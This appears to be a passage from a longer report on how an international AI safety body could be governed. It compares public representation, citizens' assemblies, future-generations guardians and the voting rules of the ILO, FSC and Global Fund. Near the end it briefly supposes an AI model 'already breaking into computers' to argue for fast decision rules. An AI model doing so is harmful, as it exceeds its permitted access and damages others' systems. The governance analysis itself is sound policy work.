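On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies signed too, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists three commitments: a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, principles of responsibility and accountability for everyone in the AI industry, and systems for sharing information and giving early warnings.

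BetaKit reports that the companies also agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French announcement set no timetable or penalties. If OpenAI were the developer in the 60-day case, its signature might help testers get access to the model, but no signatory could vote to make the company wait.

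The declaration does little to represent people abroad. The six countries together have about 140 million people, less than 2% of the world's population. When BetaKit reported on the declaration, the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. More countries could still sign, but signing gives a government no power over a developer that hasn't signed.

### Groups that speak for the public

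Four non-profit organisations also signed in Paris: LawZero, SaferAI and AI Safety Connect, which work on AI safety, and Ifri, a French foreign policy institute. They may understand the risks better than most governments do, but the public didn't choose their leaders and can't dismiss them.

Other groups, such as trade unions and consumer associations, have a stronger mandate because their members can often vote out the leaders, although those leaders answer only to their members. ICANN's directors hoped that local user groups could replace worldwide elections, but they defined users broadly enough to include universities and small businesses. Under such a definition, an association of software firms could claim to represent the public.

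Some existing bodies give civil society its own chamber. Before an AI body does the same, it should ask each group who elects its leaders, who funds it and whom it consults before it votes. A group without a mass membership could still be useful, especially for people too poor or frightened to organise, but it has a stronger claim to raise their concerns than to accept risks on their behalf.

### Why a poll is not a vote

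An opinion poll avoids self-selected voters. A random sample of 1,000 people will usually come within about three percentage points of the whole population's answer, if those who refuse to take part resemble those who agree. The views of the 668,872 Facebook users who chose to vote could have differed from those of other users by any amount.

Polls suggest that many Americans want stricter AI rules than their government does. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In another poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

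These figures are a good reason to doubt that the American public shares its government's position. But people answering a poll know that their answers decide nothing, and they may have thought about the question for only a few seconds. The pollster also chooses the options. Two people who both want independent standards could disagree about a 60-day delay after a few bad trials, or might both prefer a release to hospitals only, which wasn't an option in the poll. A safety body could use polls to notice when its decisions start to differ from public opinion, but it would need another method to let the public decide.

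### Citizens chosen by lottery

Members of a citizens' board are chosen at random, like the people in a poll, but they also get time, evidence and a vote. The political philosopher Ugur Aytac proposed such boards for large technology platforms in *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* (2024). The members would have authority over the algorithms that shape public debate, such as those that select which posts people see. Aytac wants to take this power away from companies without giving it to governments, which could use it to favour themselves.

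The same argument applies to AI safety. A developer can't court the members of a board before the draw, and a minister can't appoint friends to it. The members would still need help from expert staff.

A small board can miss small groups. If 1% of the population depends on a particular medical use of AI, a randomly selected board of 50 has a 61% chance of including none of them. Organisers can reserve places for such groups, but then someone has to choose the groups, and the board loses some of its protection against manipulation.

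A deeper objection, from the philosopher Cristina Lafont, is that after weeks of study the members no longer think like everyone else, so other citizens can't assume that the board decided as they would have. Those citizens didn't authorise the members and can't remove them. Ireland dealt with this in 2018 by holding a referendum after a citizens' assembly had recommended legalising abortion, and 66% of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. A safety body couldn't hold a referendum on every release, but a country could hold one on how much risk the body may accept.

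In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran a less ambitious exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. They recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants used an online platform called Polis to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

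The software sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns, but most statements had wide support in both. The researchers combined similar statements, kept those with broad agreement and turned them into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on balanced information and on access for people with disabilities.

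The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who used them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, including age, race and disability.

So ordinary people can write rules that work in a real AI system. But Anthropic chose the task, decided which statements to keep and had no duty to use the result, so the participants' votes were closer to answers in a good poll than to votes on a governing body. Anthropic also didn't ask them whether to release a model.

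The later effects have been modest. Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024. Its staff, with comments from outside experts, wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries how its models should behave, then decided itself which of their preferences to adopt. As of early December 2026, no large platform or AI developer appears to have given a randomly chosen board the final decision on anything important.

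Lotteries can also select people from many countries. Before the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, the organisers of a Global Assembly used a lottery to pick 100 points on a map, weighted towards densely populated areas, and recruited one person near each. People in India and China together can expect about a third of the seats, and nobody depends on a government to represent them. That assembly had no power over the summit, and interpreting for so many languages is expensive. But a global lottery is the fairest of these methods for the bank customers in the 60-day case, who could be anywhere.

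### Guardians for people not yet born

No lottery can select future people, so someone alive now has to speak for them. Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner in a 2015 law. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years and can dismiss one early only on limited grounds, such as misbehaviour. The commissioner reviews how public bodies consider the long term and makes recommendations. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow these recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way to meet the aim. It must also publish its response.

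The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales has no vote or veto. Sophie Howe, the first to hold the post, opposed a new motorway near Newport that was expected to cost more than £1 billion. The Welsh government cancelled it in 2019 because of the cost and the damage to the environment, so it is hard to tell how much her opposition mattered.

Guardians for future people depend on the politicians they are supposed to restrain, and future people can't protest if those politicians weaken the post or leave it empty. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations who could ask for time to assess bills, but it did not replace him when his term ended in 2006. Hungary set up a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and made the post subordinate to a general ombudsman about four years later.

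Future people also can't correct a guardian who misunderstands them, as voters can by replacing a politician. Suppose that two guardians disagree about the 60-day delay. One thinks future people would want every possible test because a catastrophe could prevent them from existing. The other thinks they would want faster medical progress and a richer world to inherit. Both guardians could be sincere, and no election will ever show which was right.

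This objection is weaker for some interests than for others. Future people will almost certainly need clean water and a working climate, so a guardian can argue fairly confidently against destroying either. Today's children will also be able to tell us in 20 years whether we neglected them. The objection is much stronger when a guardian has to weigh a small danger against a large benefit, which is most of what a safety body does.

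It would also be hard to decide how many votes a guardian should have. At about 130 million births a year, 13 billion people will be born in the next century, compared with about 8 billion alive today. If each counted equally, their guardian could outvote the whole living population. Weighting votes by stakes would make the imbalance worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, if we add up everyone's well-being, cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would justify delaying technological progress by more than 10 million years. A guardian who voted on that basis would support nearly any delay that made extinction even slightly less likely.

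Living voters can take future people more seriously without a guardian. Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment in Japan in which groups of three chose between more money for themselves and more for later groups. Only 28% of groups chose the option that was better for later groups, but 60% did when one member was assigned to represent them. Giving someone this job can therefore change a decision without giving that person extra votes, though the experiment doesn't show that the person represented later groups accurately.

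The political theorist Kristian Skagen Ekeli would let a third of a legislature's members postpone a law until after the next election if they think it could seriously harm future people. Voters could then remove members who had misused the power. An AI safety body could let a third of its members postpone an irreversible decision, such as publishing a model that anyone can download and copy. It would need to limit the power to such decisions, because developers with a third of the seats could otherwise postpone new safety rules.

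## Existing bodies that divide votes among interest groups

Some international organisations have given competing interests fixed shares of the vote for decades. The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919 and now a United Nations agency, adopts treaties on working conditions. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has set the rules behind a well-known label on wood and paper since 1993. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid for health programmes in poorer countries since 2002. Each has had to decide who votes on behalf of each group and what happens when one side won't agree, though none of them has to rule on AI models.

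| | ILO conference | FSC General Assembly | Global Fund board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Two government delegates, one employer and one worker per country | Economic, social and environmental members, with a third of the votes each | Ten members on the donor side and ten on the implementer side |
| Who admits members | States join by accepting the constitution, or by a vote of the conference if they are outside the UN | The board, but the assembly decides disputed cases | The bylaws fix the seats |
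| Who picks delegates | Governments, in agreement with employers' groups and unions | Each member organisation | Each constituency |
| Who pays for their work | Governments | Members, with some travel aid | Donors pay for themselves, and the Fund supports implementers |
| Votes needed | Two-thirds of votes cast, for a treaty | Two-thirds overall and a majority of each chamber | Two-thirds of each side |
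| If they can't agree | No treaty | The old rule stays | The motion fails |

### Employers and workers at the ILO

ILO delegates vote as individuals, so a Brazilian employer can side with a French employer against the Brazilian government. Across the conference, governments have half the votes, and employers and workers have a quarter each.

Each government nominates all four of its country's delegates. The ILO's constitution requires the government to choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations, "if such organisations exist" (Overheid.nl, 2015). The conference can refuse a delegate by a two-thirds vote if a government has broken this rule. But a government that bans independent unions can still try to send a worker of its own choosing. The United States gave this problem as one of its reasons for leaving the ILO in 1977, and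 rejoined in 1980.

If a government nominates an employer delegate but no worker delegate to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the employer may speak but not vote. This prevents governments from favoring one side by leaving out the other. An international AI body could copy this rule, so that a country's developers would lose their vote if the country sent nobody to represent the public. Governments keep control over which states belong to the ILO, however. According to UNHCR's copy of the ILO constitution, a state outside the UN needs the support of two-thirds of the delegates to join, including two-thirds of the government delegates who vote.

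Governments and workers together have 75% of the votes at the ILO, so employers can't stop a treaty by voting against it. But in 2005 a treaty on work in fishing failed because most employers thought the text was too detailed and abstained. There were 288 votes in favour, 8 against and 139 abstentions. An ILO vote is valid only if the votes for and against add up to at least half the number of delegates attending, which meant 297 that day. The total was 296, so the treaty would have passed if one of the abstaining employers had voted against it.

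Negotiators reworked the text, and the conference adopted it two years later by 437 votes to 2. The employers' tactic delayed protection for fishing crews but led to a treaty that employers would support. The treaty bound only the countries that ratified it. If an AI safety body's decisions bound developers immediately, without ratification, the losing side would have more reason to obstruct the vote.

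Employers have also obstructed enforcement. In 2012 they refused to agree on the list of countries whose compliance the conference would examine, because they denied that an ILO treaty protects the right to strike. The conference therefore examined no individual cases that year. The ILO's executive body, which also has government, employer and worker members, didn't ask the International Court of Justice to settle the dispute until November 2023.

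### Three chambers at the FSC

Companies, campaign groups and individuals can join the FSC without being nominated by a government. Its three chambers each have a third of the votes. The economic chamber includes loggers, manufacturers and retailers, the social chamber has unions, community groups and Indigenous organisations, and the environmental chamber has conservation groups. If 100 more timber companies join, each company's vote shrinks but the economic chamber's share stays the same. Under FSC's *Statuts* (2026), members from richer countries (the "North") and poorer ones (the "South") each have half the votes in every chamber. Individuals can have no more than 10% of the votes in each half, so a company can't gain much by signing up its staff.

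This arrangement depends on putting members in the right chamber. Applicants need letters of support from two members, and the board decides which chamber they join. Existing members can challenge an application. Employees and consultants generally join the chamber that matches the organisations they work for, which should stop a timber firm's consultant from voting in the environmental chamber. An AI body would need a similar rule for academics whose research is funded by AI developers.

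A motion passes if it wins two-thirds of all votes and more than half of the votes in each chamber, according to FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025*. Members with half of one chamber's votes can therefore block any motion, even though they have only a sixth of the total vote. Northern businesses have exactly half of the economic chamber's votes, so they can block a motion if they all vote against it.

Businesses used this power in 2022 to block Motion 30, which would have made it mandatory to trace wood through the supply chain. Some companies had been passing off uncertified wood as FSC wood. Earthsight, a campaign group that investigates illegal logging, reports in *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting in Bali* that the motion won 74% of the vote overall and 90% of the environmental chamber. It failed because only 46% of the economic chamber supported it.

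A motion to reform the culture at the FSC's headquarters won only 52% overall, so it would have failed the two-thirds test even without the economic chamber's veto, which Earthsight also blames for this defeat. At the same meeting, the social and environmental chambers used their own vetoes to reject a plan to let the FSC expel members for denigrating it, which 73% of the economic chamber had supported.

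A veto doesn't protect people if the members who are supposed to represent them vote the other way. In 2022, large majorities in all three chambers voted to let the FSC certify some plantations on land that companies had cleared of natural forest between 1994 and 2020. Supporters hoped that companies would compensate local communities to get the label. The Rainforest Action Network, a campaign group, feared that the change would reward companies that had cleared more than 2 million hectares in Indonesia, but communities that agreed with it had no veto of their own.

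Members returned to traceability in October 2025, when they approved a "roadmap" for a digital system to check the volumes of wood that companies claim to sell (FSC). A roadmap is a weaker commitment than a mandatory system, and members took three more years to agree on it. The same assembly's agenda included a proposal for a fourth, Indigenous chamber, according to FSC's *Motions Outcomes*, but the FSC does not list it among the motions that passed. With four equal chambers, an eighth of the total vote could block a motion. An Indigenous chamber could therefore have vetoed bad rules, but it would also have found it harder to pass good ones.

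### Two sides at the Global Fund

The Global Fund's board has a donor side and an implementer side. The Developing Country NGO (DCNGO) Delegation's *The Global Fund Board* explains that the two sides are meant to give equal power to those who provide most of the money and those who run the programmes. The donor side has eight seats for donor governments, one for companies and one for private foundations. The implementer side has seven seats for developing countries, two for NGOs (one from a rich country and one from a poor one), and one for someone who lives with HIV or comes from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria. This last delegate had no vote when the Fund opened.

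Governments that pledge at least $10 million to the Global Fund but don't belong to a voting constituency share a non-voting seat. The Global Fund's *Board Decisions* shows that the board asked the existing donors to write the rules for giving newcomers a voting seat, so those donors helped decide when they would have to share their power.

Under the Global Fund's bylaws (The Global Fund, 2022), if the board can't reach consensus, a motion needs the support of two-thirds of the members present on each side. When everyone attends, that is seven of the ten members on each side, so four donors can block a motion that the other 16 members support. The two NGO delegates and the community delegate can block a motion only if at least one developing-country government joins them.

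In November 2006 the Global Fund's board failed to choose a new executive director because no candidate won two-thirds of both voting blocs. It restarted the search and chose Michel Kazatchkine the following February. The three-month delay did little harm because the outgoing director could stay on, but it would be far too long in a dispute over an AI model that is already breaking into computers.

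The implementers' veto lets them block a spending plan, but neither it nor any other voting rule can make donors contribute. In 2011 the Fund's board cancelled a round of grants because donors had not provided enough money. AI developers would have an advantage similar to the donors' in a voluntary safety body, because they could withhold their models or leave.

The board can amend the bylaws at any time, but only by the same double majority. Donors therefore can't abolish the community delegate's seat alone, whereas ICANN's other directors were able to cancel the public's elections. Designers of new bodies may still find a double majority too complicated. The founding framework of the Global Community Engagement and Resilience Fund (GCERF), which supports local work against violent extremism, suggested one. GCERF's *Governance Documents Part 1* (2015) records that its secretariat proposed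 starting with a simple majority of the whole board instead, "for the sake of simplicity". Under that rule, a united minority can't block a decision.

### One motion under all three rules

The vote on Motion 30 makes it possible to compare the three rules using real numbers. Since each FSC chamber has a third of the votes, the reported figures imply that about 86% of the social chamber voted in favour. For the Global Fund's rule, suppose that the social and environmental chambers form one side and the economic chamber forms the other:

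| Rule | Requirement | Result for Motion 30 |
|---|---|---|
| ILO | Two-thirds of all votes | Passes with 74% |
| FSC | Two-thirds of all votes and more than half of each chamber | Fails, because the economic chamber is about 4 points short |
| Global Fund | Two-thirds of each side | Fails, because the economic side is about 21 points short |

Defenders of industry's veto can point out that companies join the FSC voluntarily. If the other chambers could outvote them every time, many would switch to a competing label with easier rules, and the FSC's strict rules would cover very few forests. This is a good reason for a veto in a voluntary body, such as the standards authority that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are reportedly planning. Like the landowners' argument in the water districts, this argument does not apply where the law requires firms to join.

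### Forty initiatives and one verdict

*Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), by the non-profit MSI Integrity, is the broadest study of bodies like the FSC, and its conclusion was harsh. It examined 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives that set standards for companies. All 40 had a governing body shared among different groups, standards that applied across borders and affected human rights, and some way to check whether companies complied. The study covered the content of the standards, how the initiatives monitored companies and handled complaints, and what evidence there was of any benefit.

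After ten years of work, they concluded that "this grand experiment has failed", a passage that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs* reproduces. They found that the initiatives did not hold companies accountable, protect people from abuse or get victims a remedy, but thought such bodies could help companies and their critics learn from one another and build trust. One of their main criticisms was that the people the standards were supposed to protect rarely had a serious part in running the initiatives, so professional campaigners usually spoke for them.

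The study is good evidence that a seat for civil society doesn't guarantee protection. It is much weaker evidence about whether sharing votes helps, because all 40 initiatives shared power in some way. To find out, researchers would have to compare them with similar bodies that companies alone controlled. The initiatives were also mostly voluntary, and a body that companies can ignore might fail however it distributes its votes.

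Defenders say the alternatives have problems too. Harvard International Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs*, a reply to the study, observes that the COVID-19 pandemic and the Black Lives Matter movement exposed fatal weaknesses in national and global governance. Where a government can't or won't police a company, a weak private body may be better than nothing. But a private body may give a government an excuse not to act, and California and the EU can regulate AI developers if they choose to.

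### Legitimacy, rules and harm

A body that shares votes could win people's trust without writing better rules, or write better rules that nobody follows.

Dividing votes among interest groups has a mixed effect on trust. The FSC has more than 1,000 members, and FSC's *Governance* describes its chambers as a system that many campaign groups respect as "the gold standard". But Greenpeace International left in 2018, and in 2021 Earthsight published an open letter calling for reform, supported by 33 other organisations. The Partnership on AI is a similar case. Large technology companies founded it in 2016 to develop good practices, and its board had equal numbers from companies and non-profits. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020 because it saw no sign that membership had changed how the companies behaved.

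The evidence of an effect on rules is better. In 2020, Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore compared the FSC's American rules with those of the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, a programme created by the timber industry, and found that the FSC generally required more on ecological questions. The study of 40 initiatives lacks this kind of comparison, though the two programmes also differ in ways other than their voting rules.

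It's hard to tell what the community delegate's vote has achieved at the Global Fund. The board requires the national committees that apply for grants to include people living with or affected by the diseases, a rule that community delegates wanted. But every such rule also needs the donors' support, and the board makes most decisions by consensus, so one delegate's vote rarely decides the outcome. Garrett Wallace Brown, a political theorist who studied the board, argued in 2010 that it fell short of its aim of equal deliberation because donors still had more influence. Nobody appears to have measured how often community delegates changed a decision.

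Evidence about harm comes mainly from forests. In 2015, Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak compared villages near certified and uncertified logging areas in Indonesian Borneo. They estimated that certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008 and also reduced respiratory infections. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter studied Mexican forests over roughly the following decade and found no clear effect on deforestation.

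A newer study by Zwerts and colleagues, published in 2024, measured wildlife instead of trees. They set up camera traps in 14 logging areas in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, half of them certified, and collected about 1.3 million photographs. The cameras recorded mammals weighing over 100 kilograms, such as elephants and gorillas, 2.7 times as often in the certified areas. The likely reason is that certified companies do more to stop poaching, for example by closing old logging roads. Companies that seek certification may have been more careful to begin with, but the researchers tried to reduce this bias by comparing neighbouring areas.

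These studies test the effects of FSC certification, not the effects of dividing votes among chambers. An industry-only body that required companies to close the same roads might protect just as many elephants. At most, the studies can show that rules from a body with shared votes can reduce harm where companies follow them and someone checks compliance.

### Money, information and the power to block

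Votes seem to give a group influence mainly when it has enough of them to block a decision. The Forest Stewardship Council's environmental members could stop a plan to expel critics. Non-profits held half the seats on the Partnership on AI's board, but they had little to block because the Partnership couldn't make a company do anything.

Groups without this power often walk out in protest, but it rarely works as well for them as it did for the employers at the ILO. In 2015 nine privacy and consumer groups left US government talks on a code for facial recognition because the industry wouldn't agree to ask permission before using it to identify strangers in the street. The remaining participants published a code without them. An AI safety body could prevent this by requiring some support from each chamber, but that would also let developers stop a decision by leaving. The FSC's statutes partly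 solve this problem by requiring a second vote within two months, with no minimum turnout, if too few members take part in the first.

Campaigners also need money to take part. The FSC pays for its board members' travel. When it has the funds, it also helps members who can't afford to attend the assembly, with priority for those from the South. This support doesn't cover the months of work before a vote. A timber company can pay someone to read 36 motions, but a village association may have no staff.

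Money can also weaken enforcement after a group has won a vote. Logging companies choose and pay the firms that certify them, so a strict certifier may lose customers. FSC members voted in 2017 to look into threats like this one. According to Earthsight, the resulting report acknowledged the problem, but the discussion ended in 2021 without a solution, partly because of fears that certification would become more expensive. The FSC does bar certifiers from its board, so they cannot vote there on their own supervision.

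Access to information may be the biggest difference between overseeing forests and overseeing AI. Earthsight can use satellite images to find illegal logging without a company's permission. The public's delegates on an AI safety body couldn't check a model this way, so they would need a right to see the developer's test results.

### Deciding within weeks

The ILO usually debates a new treaty at two of its yearly conferences. The FSC must give 60 days' notice before its General Assembly meets, and in the 60-day case that notice alone would take up the whole delay. Both procedures are too slow for deciding on a single release but fast enough for settling general rules, such as which tests every model has to pass.

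The FSC's board works faster. It can meet on 15 days' notice and pass a motion with seven of its 12 votes, including at least two from each chamber. But ten members have to attend, so any three can prevent a decision by staying away. If an AI body had that rule, and developers could release a model unless the body objected, three developers' delegates could prevent an objection, and so allow the release, by not attending.

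The Global Fund's board can decide by email, and a motion passes unless four members of one voting group object. A motion to refuse funding passes unless four members of each group object, so it is easier for the board to refuse funding than to approve it.

An AI safety body could treat a release in the same way. Suppose developers and their business partners had ten votes and the public's delegates had ten. Four objections from either side would block a release. If the testers recommended a 60-day delay, it would take effect unless at least four members on each side objected, so the developers couldn't overturn it alone. Four cautious delegates could keep a useful model from patients indefinitely. To reduce this risk, the body could limit each delay to 60 days and require new evidence for another.

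In an emergency, the Global Fund's chair and vice-chair can act together without waiting for the board, but they must report to it afterwards. They come from the board's two opposing voting groups, which take turns holding the chair for three years. If the two disagree, the chair decides. If an AI body used the same rules, its response to a dangerous model could depend on which group held the chair. It would be safer to let either officer order a pause and require both to agree before ending it early.
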